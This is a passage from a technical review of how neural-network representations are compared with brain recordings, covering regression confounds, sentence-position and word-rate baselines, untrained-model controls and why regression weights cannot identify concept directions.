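Testing on held-out images did not prevent this, because the problem comes from regression's ability to rescale features, not from overfitting. Suppose two models describe things only by animacy and size. The first gives animacy ten times the weight of size, and the second does the reverse. A mouse is then closer to an elephant in the first model and closer to a thimble in the second. But a linear regression without a penalty can rescale each feature freely, so both models make exactly the same predictions. In the simulations,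 the models that the fitting had changed most were among the hardest to recover.

Restricting the transformation made the true model easier to recover but lowered accuracy on real human judgements. With the most flexible transformation, several models came close to the noise ceiling on those judgements, and none was significantly better than all the others.

These percentages concern vision and behaviour, and Avitan and Golan warn that their results can't show how severe the problem is for brain data. An fMRI study of words has far fewer examples, but each provides thousands of voxel responses instead of a single choice. The cause of the problem still applies to fMRI, because any linear regression can rescale a model's features. Real experiments also have a problem that the simulations don't, because the true model, the brain itself, is never among the candidates.

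*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) argues that accuracy and correct identification need not conflict. It compares animals with each other to choose a kind of mapping, which should align the same brain area in different animals while keeping different areas apart. The study reports that such mappings can predict responses well and still distinguish between mechanisms. An equivalent for words would be to find the kind of mapping needed to predict one person's responses from another's, and allow models no more flexibility than that.

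Another remedy is to choose stimuli for which the models make different predictions, as a review described in the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* recommends. The 384 encyclopedia sentences are poorly suited to this, because most models represent two sentences about accordions as similar. Sentences that differ only in word order would be more informative, because their averaged GloVe vectors are identical but a translation model has to distinguish them.

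### Changing the fit without changing the output

Gauthier and Ivanova showed that models built for different tasks can fit brain data about equally well. The reverse also happens, at least in vision. In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) changed how well a network fits brain data while keeping its outputs almost the same.

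Many small changes to a trained network's weights hardly affect its outputs. Huang and colleagues find such changes, take a small step along them, and then briefly train the network to restore its original outputs. By repeating this, they can move the weights far from their original values. They can also steer the steps towards a goal, such as a better or worse fit to brain recordings.

Huang and colleagues used recordings from 168 sites in macaque IT cortex, made while the monkeys viewed 3,200 images of objects. They started with the vision model that ranked highest on a public leaderboard for predicting neural responses, then altered one copy to fit the responses worse and another to fit them better. The copies scored 0.618 and 0.719 on a scale where 1 is the noise ceiling, although each still gave the same top answer as the original on at least 94% of images. The scores of seven different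 architectures, tested in the same way, spanned 0.074, which is less than the gap between the two copies.

Some of this gap was specific to the data used for steering. On images and recording sites not used for steering, it shrank to 0.039, about half the spread between architectures. A smaller network's fit moved further, from 0.546 to 0.627 on held-out images. A network's outputs therefore don't determine how well it fits the brain. But ordinary training doesn't push the fit toward either extreme, so these ranges probably exaggerate how much it varies in practice.

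In another experiment, Huang and colleagues modified a network to represent images as differently as possible from its original version. Its weights changed by only 1.3%. Its accuracy on a standard image-recognition test fell by less than one percentage point, but by a common measure of similarity structure, it ended up less like its original version than an untrained network was.

Huang and colleagues did not test language models. If the same holds for hidden states, two language models could produce nearly the same text and still differ in how well they fit fMRI data. Researchers then could not attribute the better fit to what the model can do. They would need to check that a result holds across several training runs before drawing conclusions about a direction found in one run.

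### Predicting the model from the brain

Most work on vision uses encoding. A model can do well on an encoding test even if much of what it represents has no counterpart in the brain, because the regression can give irrelevant features little or no weight. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, also ran the regression the other way to test how well neurons in macaque IT cortex predict each unit of a vision network.

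Predicting neurons from model units gave very different results from predicting model units from neurons. Models that explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons often contained many units that the neurons couldn't predict. When Muzellec and Kar compared two monkeys, prediction worked about equally well in both directions, so the method alone does not produce the asymmetry. The units that matched the neurons also predicted human behaviour better. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the images mostly showed one of ten kinds of object, such as a bear, a chair or a plane, against a natural, indoor or outdoor background.

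Decoding word vectors from fMRI is also reverse prediction, but researchers studying words usually score it by whether the decoded vector identifies the right word. Muzellec and Kar score each unit separately, which is much closer to the test needed to support a claim about a concept direction.

A model can get a better reverse score without being more brainlike. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained vision networks with a penalty that controlled how quickly variance fell off from a layer's strongest directions to its weaker ones. In the networks with the steepest fall-off, macaque neurons explained 29% of the variance in their units, up from 12% without the penalty. But these networks had fewer effective dimensions, so there was less for the neurons to predict.

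The networks became worse at predicting the neurons. Kostousov and colleagues call this loss modest, but their combined score, the harmonic mean of the scores for the two directions of prediction, implies that the variance explained fell from roughly half to about a third. Language models can also differ in how their variance is spread across the directions of their embedding space, so some may be easier to decode for reasons unrelated to the brain.

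Researchers could apply Muzellec and Kar's test to a model's animacy direction, but a low score would be harder to interpret than one from monkey data. Kostousov and colleagues used macaque data averaged over 50 presentations of each image, from reliable recording sites only, while Pereira and colleagues showed each word at most six times in each format.

### Which parts of the brain response a model recovers

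An overall encoding score also doesn't show which parts of the brain response a model predicts. Suppose 80% of the variance in a brain area lies along one pattern of voxels and 20% along another. One model predicts the first pattern perfectly and misses the second. Another predicts three-quarters of the first pattern's variance and all of the second's. Both models explain 80% of the total variance, but if the second pattern tracks animacy, only the second model predicts that part of the response.

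Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, developed a way to tell such models apart. They used fMRI responses from eight people who had seen the same 515 photographs several times. For each person and visual area, they split the repetitions in half and predicted one half from the other. They repeated this with different splits to find the response patterns they could predict consistently. On average, three patterns accounted for 89% of the total weight.

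They then checked which of these patterns they could recover from other people's brains and which from vision models. They recovered most of them from other people's brains, with average coverage falling from 0.96 for the leading pattern to 0.87 for the first ten together. This comparison gives a human standard for each pattern, whereas a noise ceiling gives only one number for the whole response.

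Some models with almost the same accuracy fell short of this standard in different ways. Nakamura and colleagues compared 29 pairs, each made up of a trained network and an untrained one with the same architecture, whose accuracies were within 0.01 of each other. In 23 pairs, the difference in recovered patterns was larger than in 90% of similarly matched pairs of human brains. The trained network recovered more in 21 of those 23.

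Because these are human fMRI data, the method should be easier to transfer to words than those used in the macaque studies. It requires repeated presentations, which most word experiments have, but responses to words may be too noisy to yield many reliable patterns. Nakamura and colleagues tested only early and intermediate visual areas, and they caution that their method can't assign meanings to individual patterns, because several sets of patterns may describe the data almost equally well. To apply it to animacy, researchers would have to define a pattern in advance, such as the average response to animals minus the average response to tools. They could then check whether they can recover that pattern from both other people's brain responses and the model, using words left out of the fitting.

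## Sentence position, word rate and other confounds: Hadidi and colleagues, 2025 and 2026

A model can predict brain responses to language for reasons largely unrelated to the words' meaning. In experiments with running text, the response also varies with a sentence's position in its passage and its word count, and a language model's hidden states carry information about both. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about how much such properties contribute to a high score, mostly in relation to one influential study.

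### The claim under test

Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared how well 43 models predicted brain responses to language. The models ranged from word embeddings to GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, with 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers. GPT-2 XL did best, and in one data set it explained 100% of the variance that the noise ceiling allowed. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain responses better, which the team took as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language. Even untrained models, with random weights, did surprisingly well. The team suggested that the networks' design alone might make them somewhat brain-like.

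Schrimpf and colleagues used the passages that Pereira and colleagues had shown their participants, along with two smaller data sets. In one, five people listened to eight stories in an fMRI scanner. In the other, five people with electrodes on the surface of the brain read 52 sentences, one word at a time. All the responses came from language-responsive areas.

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed all three data sets in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. They extended the team's earlier analysis in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), which concentrated on the passages.

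### How neighbouring sentences leak into the test

Brain responses recorded a few seconds apart tend to be similar, partly because the sentences are about the same thing, but also because of factors such as drifting attention and the slow blood-oxygen signal. This similarity matters when researchers choose which sentences to hold out. Schrimpf and colleagues assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so a test sentence often had neighbours from its own passage in the training set.

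Suppose a voxel's responses to four sentences about accordions are 3, 2, 3 and 2, and its responses to four sentences about butterflies are −2, −3, −2 and −3. A researcher holds out the third sentence of each passage. Someone who knows only which passage each sentence came from can predict the held-out responses by averaging the other three in the same passage, which gives 2.3 for the accordion sentence and −2.7 for the butterfly sentence. These predictions are close to the true values of 3 and −2, even though they use no information about accordions or butterflies. If the researcher holds out the whole accordion passage instead, no accordion responses are left to average.

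Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline whose vectors contain no information about words. It gives each sentence its own number, then blurs these numbers over neighbouring sentences in the same passage. Sentences from the same passage therefore have similar vectors, while sentences from different passages have vectors at right angles.

With shuffled sentences, this baseline predicted brain responses about as well as GPT-2 XL or better in all three data sets. It accounted for more than 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in the passage data, more than half in the electrode data and nearly all in the story data. When the team held out whole passages, sentences or stories, the baseline's score fell to zero, as its design guarantees, while GPT-2 XL's fell but stayed above zero.

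Some of what the baseline explains may still come from language, because sentences in one passage share a topic. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of topic from slow drifts in the signal using these data. A shuffled test therefore can't establish whether a model's fit is genuine or spurious.

Shuffling also changes which models and layers look best. In the passage data, the early and late layers of GPT-2 XL scored highest with shuffled sentences, while the middle layers scored highest with whole passages held out. The correlation between the two sets of layer scores was between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how the team summarised the hidden states for a sentence, and the layer that looked most brain-like with shuffled sentences was one of the worst with whole passages held out.

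With whole passages held out, models like GPT-2, which read only from left to right, no longer predicted brain responses consistently better than models that also use later words. Among models that take context into account, how well a model predicted the next word did not correlate significantly with how well it predicted brain responses. Word embeddings still predicted responses less well than hidden states did, which was one of the original findings.

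Pereira and colleagues' sentence results don't have this problem, because their decoder was trained only on responses to the 180 words. The risk is greater for later studies that fitted decoders to the passages, such as Gauthier and Levy's comparison of differently trained copies of BERT. In such studies, holding out a sentence doesn't remove the problem if its neighbours remain in the training set.

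### What position, length and word embeddings explain

Even with whole passages held out, a model may predict the response because it represents simple properties of the text. Feghhi and colleagues tested this by adding predictors in order of complexity. They started with each sentence's position in the passage and its number of words, then added fixed, or static, word embeddings. They then added embeddings that distinguish the senses of a word, such as the two meanings of "mouse", and finally a representation of sentence structure.

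To obtain this last representation, they made 100 variants of each sentence by replacing its content words with others of the same grammatical type. They then averaged GPT-2 XL's hidden states over the variants, which left mainly the sentence's structure.

| Predictors | Variance explained, experiment 2 | Variance explained, experiment 3 | Share of GPT-2 XL's fit, experiment 2 | Share of GPT-2 XL's fit, experiment 3 |
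|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL alone | 3.15% | 3.71% | – | – |
| Position and length | 1.34% | 3.14% | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| + static word embeddings | 2.48% | 3.95% | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| + word senses | 2.60% | 3.98% | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| + sentence structure | 2.68% | 4.25% | 89.9% | 97.8% |
| + GPT-2 XL | 3.19% | 4.49% | – | – |

The last two columns measure overlap. Suppose GPT-2 XL explains 3% of the variance alone, the simple predictors explain 2%, and the two together explain 3.5%. GPT-2 XL then adds 1.5 percentage points to what the simple predictors explain. That is half of its 3%, so the simple predictors account for the other half. Feghhi and colleagues picked the best combination of predictors for each voxel before computing these shares, so the shares can't be calculated exactly from the other columns.

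In experiment 3, position and length alone explained 85% as much variance as GPT-2 XL. Once the team added static word embeddings, these predictors did better than GPT-2 XL. In experiment 2, position and length did less than half as well as GPT-2 XL, and adding word embeddings made up much of the difference. The embeddings in the table came from averaging another language model's hidden states for each word, but GloVe gave similar results, with shares of 85% and 90%.

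Hadidi and colleagues found much the same in the published version. Position, word rate and GloVe together accounted for more than 85% of GPT-2 XL's fit to the passage data. Word rate here is the number of words in a sentence, or in each two-second stretch of a story. Adding GPT-2 XL to these predictors significantly improved predictions in only 3.4% of voxels. Three other language models, including one from Meta's Llama 3.2 family, gave similar results.

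Position alone accounted for more than 80% of GPT-2 XL's fit to the electrode data. Position and word rate accounted for nearly all of its fit to the story data, but that fit was so small that the percentage means little. Feghhi and colleagues had found in their earlier analysis that GPT-2 XL predicted the responses to the stories no better than chance.

Sentence position and word rate also accounted for about 55% of GloVe's fit to the passage data, and adding GloVe to them significantly improved predictions in only 7.6% of voxels. This is partly because a sentence's vector is the sum of its word vectors, so longer sentences tend to have longer vectors. A good encoding score for GloVe on these passages therefore doesn't measure how much information about word meaning GloVe shares with the brain response. That shared information may account for less than half of the score.

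There are two reasons not to read these percentages as the share of the fit that is spurious. The first is that position may be a proxy for content. The passages in experiment 2 present information in a consistent order. If the first sentence usually defines an instrument and the last describes how people play it, a voxel that responds to definitions will seem to respond to position. In the electrode data, activity rises over the course of a sentence, and the researchers who collected those data interpreted the rise as a sign of the brain building up the sentence's meaning. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether position matters in itself or because of the content that goes with it.

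The other reason is that a small set of predictors has an advantage when data are scarce. Position and length are represented by five numbers and a hidden state by 1,600, but the experiments had only 384 and 243 sentences. A regression can learn five weights fairly well from so few noisy examples, but it will learn 1,600 badly. The team reduced this problem by giving each set of predictors its own ridge penalty, but they note that overfitting may still put language models at a disadvantage. With several hours of data per person, complex predictors could do much better relative to simple ones.

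Sentence position is less likely to explain how Pereira and colleagues' decoder told apart two sentences from the same passage. The decoder was trained on single words, so it could not have learned how brain responses change from the first sentence of a passage to the last. Position could have helped it only if, for example, the response to an opening sentence happened to resemble the response to a certain kind of word.

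### Why untrained models do well

An untrained language model has learned nothing about English, and Feghhi and colleagues traced its success to how the network handles position and length. GPT-2 adds a vector to each word that depends only on the word's place in the text. In an untrained network these vectors are random, but they are the same for every text. The third sentences of two passages take up roughly the same places, so when researchers add up the hidden states over each sentence, the totals are similar.

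Sentence length affects the model's representations through a step in each layer that pushes negative numbers towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The average output of this step is therefore positive, so the total across words grows with the length of the sentence.

Position and length accounted for 98.4% of the untrained model's fit in experiment 2 and 100% in experiment 3. After correcting for the number of tests, Feghhi and colleagues found no voxel where the untrained model improved on predictions from these two properties. Hadidi and colleagues found a share above 98% in all three data sets. So the good scores of untrained models are poor evidence that these networks have a brain-like design, at least for models of this size and on these data.

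### How far the criticism reaches

Nastase (2025) commented on the preprint of the 2026 paper in *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues*. He is a neuroscientist who has published many comparisons of this kind, including the one with *The Little Prince* in three languages. He agrees that researchers should basically never use shuffled splits with data like these, and calls the team's criticism of the earlier methods "unequivocally correct". He worries mainly that readers will take this criticism as a judgment on the whole field.

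Nastase lists studies that he thinks escape the problem. Caucheteux, King and colleagues state in several papers that they held out continuous stretches of data. Huth's group, whose work includes Antonello and colleagues' map of 100 sets of language features, typically tests on a story not used in training. Toneva and colleagues (2022) held out separate scanner runs. Hasson's group, with which Nastase has often worked, also held out continuous stretches. He describes the list as biased towards work he knows, but Hadidi and colleagues' published paper supports his general point. They reviewed 28 studies that used other data sets and found shuffled splits in only one.

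Nastase points out that many fMRI studies have controlled for word rate since 2016. Hadidi and colleagues say that controls for position are much rarer. Antonello and colleagues had earlier found that the signal changes systematically during the first 100 seconds of a story, so they left that period out of the test.

Nastase also argues that the three data sets are unusual. They have few participants and short, rather artificial texts, which may give language models little information to use. The analysis also used only areas that respond strongly to sentences in general, but an encoding model needs voxels whose responses differ from one sentence to another. Simple properties such as position might predict responses unusually well in areas chosen this way.

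One of the disputed results has some support from other data sets. Caucheteux and King (2022) found that models that were better at predicting the next word also fitted brain responses better, using fMRI data from 100 people and magnetic recordings from 95. Hadidi and colleagues describe the evidence from other data sets as mixed but leaning towards this relationship. Even if the relationship is real, Antonello and Huth's objection to treating it as evidence of prediction in the brain still applies.

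The published paper is more cautious than the preprint. The abstract of the 2025 preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, attributed the interesting connections in the three data sets largely to fragile methods and overlooked confounds. The 2026 abstract says that "some apparent alignment" arose this way and notes that many studies avoid these mistakes. The team also fixed a smaller flaw that Nastase had spotted: they had rescaled the predictors using the test data as well as the training data.

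### Whether training on language adds anything

If position and length explain why untrained models do well, the useful comparison is between a trained model and an otherwise identical untrained one. Several studies have made this or a similar comparison, with conflicting results.

*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) compares models trained on text with three trained on protein sequences. The protein models had a similar design and also learned to fill in missing items. On the 243 sentences of experiment 3, the protein models scored at most 0.03, where 1 is the noise ceiling, while the weakest text model scored 0.23. Parra concludes that the correspondence with brain responses depends on exposure to human language.

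The gap is large, but a protein model is a poor substitute for an untrained language model. Its vocabulary consists mainly of letters for amino acids, so it probably can't represent which English words a sentence contains. An untrained language model can, because it gives each word or word fragment its own random vector. Parra did not include an untrained language model, and does not mention keeping sentences from the same passage together when splitting the data.

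Parra also found that removing position information from the text models lowered their scores by as much as 0.4, and took this as a sign that word order matters. But the scores would also fall if they had depended partly on sentence position or length. Removing position information from a trained model also disrupts everything the model computes from it, so we can't tell from the drop which explanation is right.

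A year later, Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, ran a better-controlled comparison with random-weight models. He trained 25 copies of the smallest GPT-2 design, five on each of five kinds of text: simple English stories, Python code, C functions, and the same functions as assembly code and as machine code. Three more copies kept their random weights. He averaged each model's correlation with the brain responses over all 12 layers.

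| Data set | Random weights | Code | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, experiment 3 | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| 1,000 separate sentences | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Stories heard in the scanner | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Electrode recordings | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Training on stories helped with the first two data sets, while training on code made almost no difference. The advantage of stories over code was significant in both after correction for 12 tests. The advantage of stories over random weights was about as large but was not significant after the correction, mainly because there were only three random models. Still, every story model beat every random model on both data sets. In the other two data sets, stories and code did not differ significantly.

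Each of the 1,000 separate sentences had six words and no surrounding passage, so neither sentence position nor word count can explain the scores. The random models still reached a correlation of 0.274, which was 84% of the story models' correlation. Their random word vectors may have helped, because a regression can use them to learn that certain words go with stronger responses. Rare words also tend to be split into more fragments, so even an untrained model has some information about word frequency.

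Another of Parra's experiments makes the benefit of training harder to attribute to concepts. He replaced each content word in the training stories with a made-up word, using the same replacement throughout. A model trained on these stories can learn that some made-up word behaves like the name of an animal, but not that "dog" does. He then tested the models on the ordinary English sentences of experiment 3. The models trained on the altered stories averaged 0.115 and those trained on the original stories averaged 0.107, but the difference was not significant.

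The story models' gain from training therefore seems to depend little on the meanings of particular content words. If so, the gain is poor evidence for a shared direction such as animacy, since a model can't place "dog" on the animate side if it has never learned how people use the word. However, there were only three models of each kind, all very small by current standards, and larger models might depend more on word meaning.

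Model size is also a confound because larger models have longer hidden states, which can help a regression fit brain responses even when the network is untrained. Each number in such a network's hidden state is a random mixture of the words so far. The more of these mixtures the regression can combine, the more likely some combination is to follow the brain response.

Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models*, controlled for this using Pythia, a family of language models available in many sizes both before and after training. They used two fMRI data sets and three sets of reading times. Larger trained models usually predicted the human data better, but so did larger untrained ones. To measure the benefit of training, the researchers subtracted each untrained model's score from its trained counterpart's. They did this at four layer depths in each data set, and in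 14 of the 20 cases the benefit shrank significantly as models grew. In both fMRI data sets, it fell to about zero for models with more than a few billion parameters.

This is a good reason not to treat the higher scores of larger models as a sign that they are more brain-like, but it is weaker evidence that training adds nothing. For the passages, Lin and colleagues split the data as Schrimpf and colleagues did, with sentences from the same passage in both the training and test sets. A large untrained network could score well on such a split, because neighbouring sentences share most of their preceding text and so have similar hidden states. That may also be why the larger untrained models predicted responses better than position and length did, unlike in Feghhi and colleagues' analysis of GPT-2 XL. When Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages, training clearly helped GPT-2 XL in experiment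 2.

### A test that no model passes

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, proposes a much stricter standard called L-PACT. A result counts as alignment only if it passes every one of the following tests:

- The model predicts held-out brain responses better than simple properties of the text and better than the best of several control models.
- The model's pattern of similarity to different brain locations resembles the pattern that a real brain location shows.
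- Removing one kind of information from the model, such as sentence structure, harms prediction most where that information should matter.
- The result reaches a set fraction of the agreement between repeated brain recordings.
- The result holds across enough participants and recording sessions.

A high score on one test can't make up for failing another. Jia applied the rule to 146 combinations of model, data set and type of information, and none passed even the test of prediction. In every case, the control models explained the apparent match.

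The model has to beat the best of several demanding controls, which is hard if the scores are noisy. If a model and eight controls were all equally good, the model would come first only one time in nine. The controls include random numbers that are as smooth over time as the model's hidden states, and the real hidden states shifted to the wrong moment in the recording. Another control assigns hidden states to the wrong layer, so a model can fail because a different layer of the same model scores higher. Jia reports that even if any single type of control were dropped, no case would pass everything.

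The main weakness is that most of the hidden states in this analysis failed to predict the recordings even before any control, which left little to explain. Only 35 of 414 comparisons gave a positive correlation between predicted and actual responses, whereas many other studies report clear above-chance prediction. The problem may lie in the models, which had at most 1.7 billion parameters, or in how the analysis linked them to the recordings.

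Jia checked that the procedure can detect a real match. An artificial signal passed all the tests. When Jia used real brain recordings in place of a model, they passed the similarity pattern and agreement tests in one data set but not in another. Jia did not run the prediction and removal tests on these recordings, so it is unclear whether even another person's brain would pass the full set.

L-PACT also has little direct bearing on fMRI. Of the 146 cases, 134 came from magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic field from outside the head, and 12 came from electrodes inside the skull. These methods follow activity from one millisecond to the next, so their problems of timing and noise differ from those of fMRI. Jia presents the result as a limit on what these data can support and does not claim that no model could pass.

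### Confounds when people see single words

Most of this criticism concerns running text. The experiment with 180 words used no passages, so the words had no position within one. Each word also appeared several times, so slow drifts in the signal should largely average out if the order changed between repetitions. Sentence position and leakage between neighbouring sentences therefore cannot easily explain why decoders can identify held-out words.

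Experiments with single words also have confounds. The description of *SIGNAL*, a data set for comparing brains and language models, cites consistent evidence that the properties of words affect neural responses, and recommends materials that control for them. In the 180-word experiment, the most obvious confounds are a word's frequency, length and concreteness. "Table" is short, common and concrete, while "argumentatively" is long, rare and abstract. GloVe vectors reflect frequency and, through it, length. They also reflect concreteness, since concrete and abstract words appear in different contexts. A decoder that picked up only these three properties could therefore tell the two words apart.

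Testing a decoder on a different kind of display, as Oota and colleagues did, rules out some explanations, but not those based on how common or concrete a word is. "Table" is equally common and concrete whether it appears with a picture, a sentence or a word cloud, so these properties carry over between displays just as its meaning does.

These properties could contribute a lot, though how much is unknown. By Shirakawa and colleagues' formula, a decoder that only separated concrete words from abstract ones, but did so perfectly, would reach a pairwise accuracy of about 0.75 on a list with equal numbers of each. No real decoder would separate them perfectly, so the decoder in the 180-word experiment must have recovered more than this distinction.

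Researchers could adapt Feghhi and colleagues' method to single words without new scans. They would measure how well a word's frequency, number of letters, part of speech and rated concreteness predict the brain response to held-out words, then check how much adding GloVe improves the prediction. For decoding, a simpler option, which also needs no new scans, is to compute pairwise accuracy only for pairs of words that match on these four properties.

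Unlike frequency and word length, concreteness is part of what a word means. Removing its effects would also remove some of the meaning that brains and models may share. This is less of a problem when testing animacy, because researchers can choose equally concrete words for animals and objects. "Camel" and "wagon", for instance, both have five letters, are fairly uncommon in everyday conversation, and name large, visible things.

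Pictures would confound even a well-matched list of this kind. Photographs of animals usually include eyes, fur and natural backgrounds, and photographs of vehicles usually don't, so a pattern that separates the two could come from these visual differences. A test of animacy would therefore need to use only printed or spoken words. That would probably lower the scores, since decoding was most accurate with pictures in the 180-word experiment.

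## Why regression weights do not identify concept directions: Zeng and Gallant, 2025

Suppose researchers ran the animacy test with well-matched printed words, such as "camel" and "wagon", and the decoder worked. This would show that brain responses carry information about animacy, but not that the brain shares the model's animacy direction. Better scans would not help, because the problem is in the regression.

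### Rotating the model's space

Take a ridge decoder that uses the same voxels and the same λ for every dimension. Measured from the average vector, its output is a mixture of the training words' vectors, m₁y₁ + … + mₙyₙ, and the weights m depend only on the brain responses and λ. Now apply one rotation, Q, to every word vector in the model. The weights stay the same, so the new output is

m₁Qy₁ + … + mₙQyₙ = Q(m₁y₁ + … + mₙyₙ)

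which is the old output rotated by Q. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so every cosine between a decoded vector and a text vector is the same as before. Pairwise accuracy, rank accuracy and the table of similarities therefore don't change either.

For example, suppose a space has only two axes, animacy and size. If a word's text vector is (1, 0) and the decoder returns (0.6, 0.2), the cosine between them is 0.95. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (0.28, 0.57), and the cosine is still 0.95. But the first axis now measures animacy minus size, and the second measures animacy plus size. A high cosine supports both pairs of axes equally, so it can't show that the brain organises things by animacy and size.

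The same holds for encoding, because the weights rotate along with the vectors and the ridge penalty depends only on the weights' overall length. *Connecting concepts in the brain by mapping cortical representations of semantic relations* predicts the responses of 59,421 voxels to spoken stories from 300-dimensional word2vec vectors, and states that each dimension "encoded a distinct semantic feature". Successful prediction doesn't support that description, because any rotation of the vectors would yield 300 different features and exactly the same predictions. Word2vec's training doesn't single out these axes either, because its objective depends only on dot products between vectors.

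The result is exact only if the regression treats all directions alike. Gallant Lab's *Selected Publications* summarises a 2019 study by Nunez-Elizalde, Huth and Gallant on this point. Ridge regression is equivalent to assuming that the weights follow a spherical normal distribution, which stays the same under any rotation. Banded ridge regression drops this assumption by giving each set of features, such as word meanings or speech sounds, its own λ. Rotating the features within one set still changes nothing, but a rotation that mixes the sets does.

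Pereira and colleagues' decoder isn't exactly neutral between axes either, because they set λ and scored voxels separately for each GloVe dimension. Researchers could use this to test the axes by randomly rotating GloVe many times and refitting the decoder each time. If the decoder performed better with the original axes than with nearly all the rotated ones, that would be some evidence that the original axes are special.

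Stretching the space, unlike rotating it, can change the scores. Multiplying every word's animacy by ten stretches the decoded vectors in the same way, but their cosines then depend mostly on animacy, so the decoding score can rise or fall although the brain data are the same. In encoding, a regression without a penalty can undo the stretch, but ridge regression can't undo it completely. An animacy weight one-tenth the size now has the same effect on the prediction but adds only a hundredth as much to the penalty, so the model can use animacy with little penalty. A ridge score therefore depends on how much the space varies in one direction compared with another, such as animacy compared with size, but still not on which axes describe the space.

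### What a decoder for one direction receives

Testing a single direction seems to avoid the problem of axes. For a direction u and a word with vector z, the decoder's target is a single number, the dot product z·u. The decoder is therefore trained only on brain images and these numbers, with no other information about the model's space.

Suppose people had rated the same words for animacy and their average ratings happened to equal those numbers. A decoder trained on the ratings would have the same weights and the same accuracy on held-out words. Successful decoding therefore shows only that the brain responses carry the concept, which is the weakest of the four claims, and not that the brain has anything corresponding to the model's direction.

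The list doesn't determine which direction it came from. Because 180 GloVe vectors can't span 300 dimensions, some directions are perpendicular to all of them, and adding any of these to u leaves all 180 numbers unchanged. The new direction could be nearly perpendicular to u and could rank robots, corals and other words outside the list quite differently, but it would have the same decoding score.

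Rating-like numbers do predict brain responses in practice. In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) used 65 ratings of experience like those in Anderson and colleagues' study, but had four language models produce them. Each model rated how strongly a property applies to a word, given the ten words before it. For instance, "knife" should score lower on pleasantness in "he cut himself with a knife" than in a sentence about chopping vegetables. The researchers averaged the four models' ratings and used no vectors from inside the models.

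These ratings correlated at 0.77 with people's ratings of 535 isolated words. Kolling and colleagues then fitted encoding models to seven people's responses to nine spoken stories and tested them on a tenth. The ratings predicted responses in language regions, and did so better when the models were given the context.

*Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* uses even fewer features: the answers to 35 yes/no questions about each ten-word stretch of a story. A language model answered the questions. The correlation between predicted and actual responses averaged 0.097 across three people, 13.9% higher than with a word embedding. That embedding has 985 numbers per word, according to *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models*.

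The evidence for a model's direction would be stronger if it predicted brain responses better than human ratings do on words where the two disagree. For example, the animacy direction might give "storm" and "robot" higher scores than people do. If brain responses to such words, held out from training, fit the model's scores better than they fit the ratings, the model has captured something that the ratings don't. Good decoding on words where the scores and ratings agree can't show this.

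### Three concepts in two dimensions

A single list of numbers also leaves out how a direction relates to the model's other directions. Those relations matter in superposition, where a space holds more concepts than dimensions, so the concept directions overlap. The vector for a combination of concepts is then roughly the sum of the vectors for its parts. In an example from *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), a network's vectors for an elephant and a pink ball add up to approximately its vector for an image of both. Superposition works if only a few of the many possible concepts are present at once.

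Suppose a two-dimensional space represents three concepts, with time at (1, 0), number at (0, 1) and place at (1, 1). If an encoding model gives a voxel the weights (1, 1), it predicts a response of 1 to a time word, 1 to a number word and 2 to a place word. A researcher who wants to know which concepts the voxel is tuned to can describe these weights as one unit of the place direction, or as one unit of time plus one unit of number. Both descriptions give the same prediction for every word, so no amount of data can distinguish between them.

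Voxels with opposite preferences can also have the same weights. The table shows the best fits to one word of each kind, without a penalty or a constant.

| | Time word (1, 0) | Number word (0, 1) | Place word (1, 1) | Best-fitting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel that responds only to places | 0 | 0 | 3 | (1, 1) |
| Voxel that responds only to times and numbers | 3 | 3 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| Responses that these weights predict | 1 | 1 | 2 | |

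The dense model can't describe either voxel correctly, because it requires the response to a place word to equal the sum of the responses to the other two kinds of word. Testing on held-out words would reveal the error in the second fit, which predicts the strongest response to words that don't activate the voxel. Such errors are harder to trace in real data, because correlations around 0.1 leave most of the response unexplained anyway, and a real embedding may hold thousands of overlapping concepts instead of three.

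### Giving each concept its own dimension

In *Disentangling Superpositions*, Zeng and Gallant (2025) try to solve the problem of superposition. They note that when distinct features lie along correlated directions, different combinations of those directions can produce the same predicted brain activity. A voxel's weights then don't identify the concepts it responds to, even if they predict its activity well.

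Zeng and Gallant's Sparse Concept Encoding Model first converts each word's dense embedding into a longer list of non-negative numbers, most of them zero. Each number is the amount of one "concept atom" in the word, and the method learns these atoms from the embeddings. A regression then predicts each voxel's response from the atoms, so each voxel gets one weight per atom.

Methods of this kind usually describe a word vector z as

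z ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ

where d₁ to dₖ are the atoms' directions, which are the same for all words, and a₁ to aₖ are the amounts of each atom in this word. The method looks for directions and amounts that reproduce the vectors closely while keeping most of the amounts at zero. Researchers can then name an atom by looking at the words that contain most of it.

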